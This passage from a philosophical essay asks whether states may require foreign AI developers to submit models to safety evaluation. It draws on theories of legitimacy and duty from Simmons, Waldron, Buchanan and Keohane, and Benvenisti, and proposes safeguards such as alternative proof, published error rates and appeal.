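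The difficulty is in the words "apply to us". Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines that some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, creates jobs and pays unemployment benefits, all as justice demands. The Institute then writes to Simmons, who has had nothing to do with it, and asks for his dues. Its rules are for philosophers and he is a philosopher, but he thinks he plainly has no duty to pay.

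Simmons distinguishes three ways in which an institution can apply to someone. It applies weakly if the person fits a description in its rules. It applies territorially if the person was born and grew up where it enforces its rules. It applies strongly if the person has consented or has accepted substantial benefits. He argues that only strong application creates a duty to comply, and that this duty comes from what the person did, not from the justice of the institution. He accepts that we have a duty to support just institutions where this is not too inconvenient, but that duty covers all of them equally and doesn't bind anyone to one in particular.

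If the participating states wrote to C that their rules cover every developer that trains with more than 10²⁶ operations, those rules would apply to C only weakly. C could also point out that it has the same duty to support a just regime in its own country.

Waldron replies that an institution can be just while dealing only with a limited group. Someone is an insider if part of the institution's purpose is to do justice to that person's claims along with other people's. New Zealand's tax system is meant to be fair to the country's residents, so they must accept its decisions. A Frenchman in France is an outsider and has a smaller duty not to undermine the system. Waldron thinks French officials broke this duty when they obstructed New Zealand's investigation of the Rainbow Warrior attack.

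Waldron draws on Kant to explain why justice may have borders. Kant thought that people who live "unavoidably side by side" must submit to a common legal order to avoid violent conflict. They should begin with their neighbours, with whom conflicts are most frequent and dangerous, and extend the order as they come into contact with more people.

An institution must also be effective and legitimate. Waldron calls an institution legitimate when there is a good reason to recognise it instead of its rivals. Often it is enough that the institution is already established and unchallenged. Popular support can also single it out, and that support counts even for people who did not give it.

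Waldron replies that the philosophers' institute may run its affairs fairly, but justice does not require anyone to help philosophers. If people in Montana set up an effective institute for the homeless, and the homeless were entitled to more than they receive, he thinks we might have to pay whatever the institute decided we owed. He admits that this conclusion is uncomfortable.

An evaluator that prevents epidemics is much more like the institute for the homeless. C is probably an insider when it sells in Norway, because Norwegian law must fairly settle what C may do and what protection its customers can expect. If C sells only at home, it begins as an outsider, and its duty not to undermine the regime would forbid it from bribing a British evaluator or helping another firm train a model to deceive one.

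But if C's model could cause an epidemic, C's staff and the people of Norway are in a sense living side by side. Kant's reasoning then supports extending the legal order to include both. I think this helps Norway less than it seems to, because it is a reason for Norway and C's home country to create a common institution. Norway can't simply declare that its existing agreement with Britain is that institution.

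Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes, suggests that Waldron's reply looks circular, since states write the rules that determine who their own insiders are. Waldron could answer that the limits have to follow from the purpose of the rule, so a rule against epidemics may cover those who might cause one, but a rule about office hours may not. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) argues that he confuses the natural duty of justice with the duty not to harm, and that his distinction between insiders and outsiders fails unless a theory of fairness supports it. The 2007 paper's first criticism matters little for AI, because if C's duty is a duty not to harm, it rests on imposed risk and is just as strong.

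### What outsiders can object to

C might accept that it should prove its model safe but still reject the participants' claim to set the test, because it had no part in writing the standard. Another group of states may also claim the same authority. The evaluators may be wrong, and the states and companies that wrote the standard may profit from keeping C out.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, offer a way to judge such complaints. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. A legitimate institution does not have to be fully just, because people disagree so much about justice that requiring it in full would leave them with no institutions to work with.

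They reject the idea that the consent of states is enough. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state can hardly refuse to join a body such as the WTO when staying out would be so costly. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, because no worldwide political community exists to support it. Their own standard has three parts:

- Democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to the institution.
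- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and follows its own procedures and goals.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to criticise it, and can revise its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

There is a strong presumption that a legitimate agreement has the consent of democratic states, but no single state has a veto. The refusal of C's home country would not make the agreement illegitimate if it were the only democracy to stay out, but C would have a serious objection if most democracies did. Meeting more of the three requirements in the second part strengthens an institution's claim to legitimacy, so an institution that falls short on one may still have a reasonable claim.

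An evaluation regime would pass the injustice test fairly easily, since by injustice Buchanan and Keohane mean mainly violations of basic human rights. They acknowledge that this does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions. The requirement that an institution follow its own rules is more useful to C. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly against countries with powerful patrons. If the participating states let a signatory release a model with a score of 45 but refused C's model with the same score, they would fail in the same way.

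Accountability may not help if an institution answers to the wrong people. The World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, but Buchanan and Keohane say this does not ensure that it considers the people its rules affect. An evaluator could likewise answer to five governments and six large developers, satisfy all of them, and still treat C badly. C therefore needs a way to challenge both the evaluator's decisions and the choice of who holds it to account. Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld the information needed for such challenges, much as a buyer would suspect a used car that the seller won't let a mechanic examine.

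Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what legitimacy requires depends partly on the communities that must accept an institution's authority. A scheme under which OpenAI and Anthropic recognised each other's results could therefore be acceptable to both and still lack legitimacy for C or for the public.

### Who should have a say

According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. C could use this principle against the participants, since their standard affects its staff and customers, and Norwegians could use it against C, since its decision to release a model affects them. The principle therefore doesn't settle which side has authority, but it counts against either side deciding without hearing the other.

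Equal votes would not be a good way to hear both. If 5.6 million Norwegians each faced a tiny inconvenience and 2,000 of C's employees could lose their jobs, the Norwegians would win every vote. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses this problem of unequal stakes and sees an advantage in agreements that each state is morally free to join or refuse. That freedom lets C's country protect C, but it doesn't help Norwegians protect themselves from C.

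It is also hard to say who is affected. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that if the principle covers everyone a decision might possibly affect, almost everyone should vote on almost everything. Buchanan and Keohane don't require all affected people to take part in judging an institution, though they expect their standard to give people more opportunities to do so. A right to comment on a draft and receive an answer is much more practical than a vote, and would give C most of what it can reasonably ask for.

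Benvenisti (2011), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, bases a similar position on the nature of the state. He argues that governments are trustees for humanity as well as for their own citizens, so they must consider how their policies affect foreigners even when no treaty requires it. On this view, Norway would have to consider the burden its test places on C, and C's home government would have to consider the danger that C's model poses to Norwegians.

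As described in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti's idea of trusteeship gives foreigners a voice in a state's decisions but does not justify intervention in another state's affairs, so it gives Norway no power over C. If C's government hears Norway's evidence, weighs it honestly and still allows the release, it may have done everything this theory requires. That is a weakness when the danger is an epidemic, and Norway would have to rely on the argument from imposed risk instead.

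The legal status of the idea is uncertain. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, notes that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, when discussing fairness between generations. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a research project on his theory goes further by claiming that the law already imposes some duties towards outsiders. The best evidence may be in trade law. Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon (2017), in *The Law of Strangers*, find that regard for outsiders has played a significant role in WTO disputes since 1995. *US–Shrimp* shows how this can force a government to hear the exporters it wants to exclude.

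### The safeguards that follow

Each argument for authority over outsiders comes with conditions, and the objections add more. Together they suggest six safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the participating states would do | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative proof | Accept any test that detects the danger equally well, whoever runs it | Imposed risk; Raz |
| Proportionate cost | Require an expensive test only when there is evidence of serious danger | Imposed risk; Buchanan and Keohane |
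| Published error rates | Report how often each evaluator is wrong in blind trials | Raz; Buchanan and Keohane |
| Reasons | Publish draft standards, answer comments and explain each refusal | Benvenisti; Buchanan and Keohane |
| Appeal | Let a developer contest a result before people who did not produce it | Evaluators' mistakes; the all-affected principle |
| Open accession | Let any state join that meets published conditions, with a say in later standards | The all-affected principle; Waldron |

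Alternative proof is the most important of these, because without it the participants would demand obedience to their own evaluator instead of protection from danger. Open accession matters less to C than it may seem, because only C's government can use it.

An appeal body should order a new test only if it finds a specific fault in the first, such as a broken scoring program, because giving every failed model a second try at another laboratory would let more dangerous models through. Suppose each of two laboratories wrongly fails 5 per cent of harmless models and misses 10 per cent of dangerous ones, independently of the other. A second try would cut the share of harmless models blocked from 5 to 0.25 per cent, but would raise the share of dangerous models that get through from 10 to 19 per cent.

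Whether a cost is proportionate should depend mostly on the danger the model poses rather than the firm's size, since a small company's model can help someone make a pathogen just as much as a large company's can. Starting with a cheap screening test can save most of the money. If 100 models each take a $20,000 screening test and five go on to the full $2m evaluation, the total is $12m instead of $200m. If one of those five belongs to a firm that can't afford $2m, the participants could pay for the evaluation, since it protects them too.

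### Two releases by developer D

Suppose D is preparing to publish the weights of two models. One is large and can guide a novice through making a pathogen once someone removes its safeguards. The other is small and translates recipes.

D owes people in Norway adequate precautions before it publishes the large model, even though it has signed nothing and gained nothing from them. Because D can't recall the weights, it has to show before publishing that its precautions are adequate, and a test with the safeguards left on would provide very little evidence of that. D does not have to use a British laboratory. If its home laboratory tests the model just as well and finds the danger, D has a decisive reason not to publish, and publishing would be wrong even if no state could punish D.

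D can't justify skipping the test by arguing that another developer will soon publish something equally dangerous, because D can't know how much danger its own model adds until someone has tested it.

The translation model looks different only once someone has checked it, though a comparison with older public models or the $20,000 screening test should be enough. If the participants' code required a full evaluation of every open release, D would do nothing wrong by ignoring that rule for this model. The agreement is the same in both cases, and D has still accepted nothing from it.

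### Two blocs that claim developer C

Suppose a northern and a southern bloc each have their own evaluators and claim authority over C everywhere. The northern bloc requires a test of whether the model helps with pathogens, and the southern bloc requires a test of whether operators can shut the model down.

C can take both tests, and has good reason to if each bloc's evaluators are the best in their own subject. Raz's account allows this, since an authority may be legitimate on one subject and not on another. Waldron's account fits less well, because he thinks only one institution can be legitimate for a given set of claims. He suggests choosing between rivals by their effectiveness or popular support. Each bloc would probably win on its own territory, but neither would win worldwide, so C should follow each bloc's rules when it sells in that bloc's territory.

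A direct conflict is harder to resolve. Suppose both blocs test for pathogens, and the northern laboratory passes C's model while the southern one fails it. Assume a 10 per cent chance, before any test, that the model is dangerous, and the error rates from the appeal example for both laboratories. The northern pass alone lowers that chance to about 1.2 per cent, and the southern failure then raises it to about 17 per cent. C should therefore hold the model back while someone investigates, even if it has no duty to obey the southern bloc, because the failure is evidence of danger.

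That changes if the southern bloc fails foreign models for political reasons. If its laboratory fails half of all harmless foreign models and still fails 90 per cent of dangerous ones, the chance that the model is dangerous after the split verdict is about 2 per cent. C could then reasonably give the failure little weight. The southern bloc could restore its credibility by publishing its error rates for foreign and domestic models separately.

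C might also be unable to obey both blocs, for example if the northern one demands access to the model's written reasoning and the southern one forbids C to share it with foreigners. C could ask a laboratory trusted by both blocs to read the reasoning inside the southern bloc and send only its findings north. If either bloc refuses this arrangement, C may have to give up one market, but it would still owe people in both blocs proof that its model is safe.
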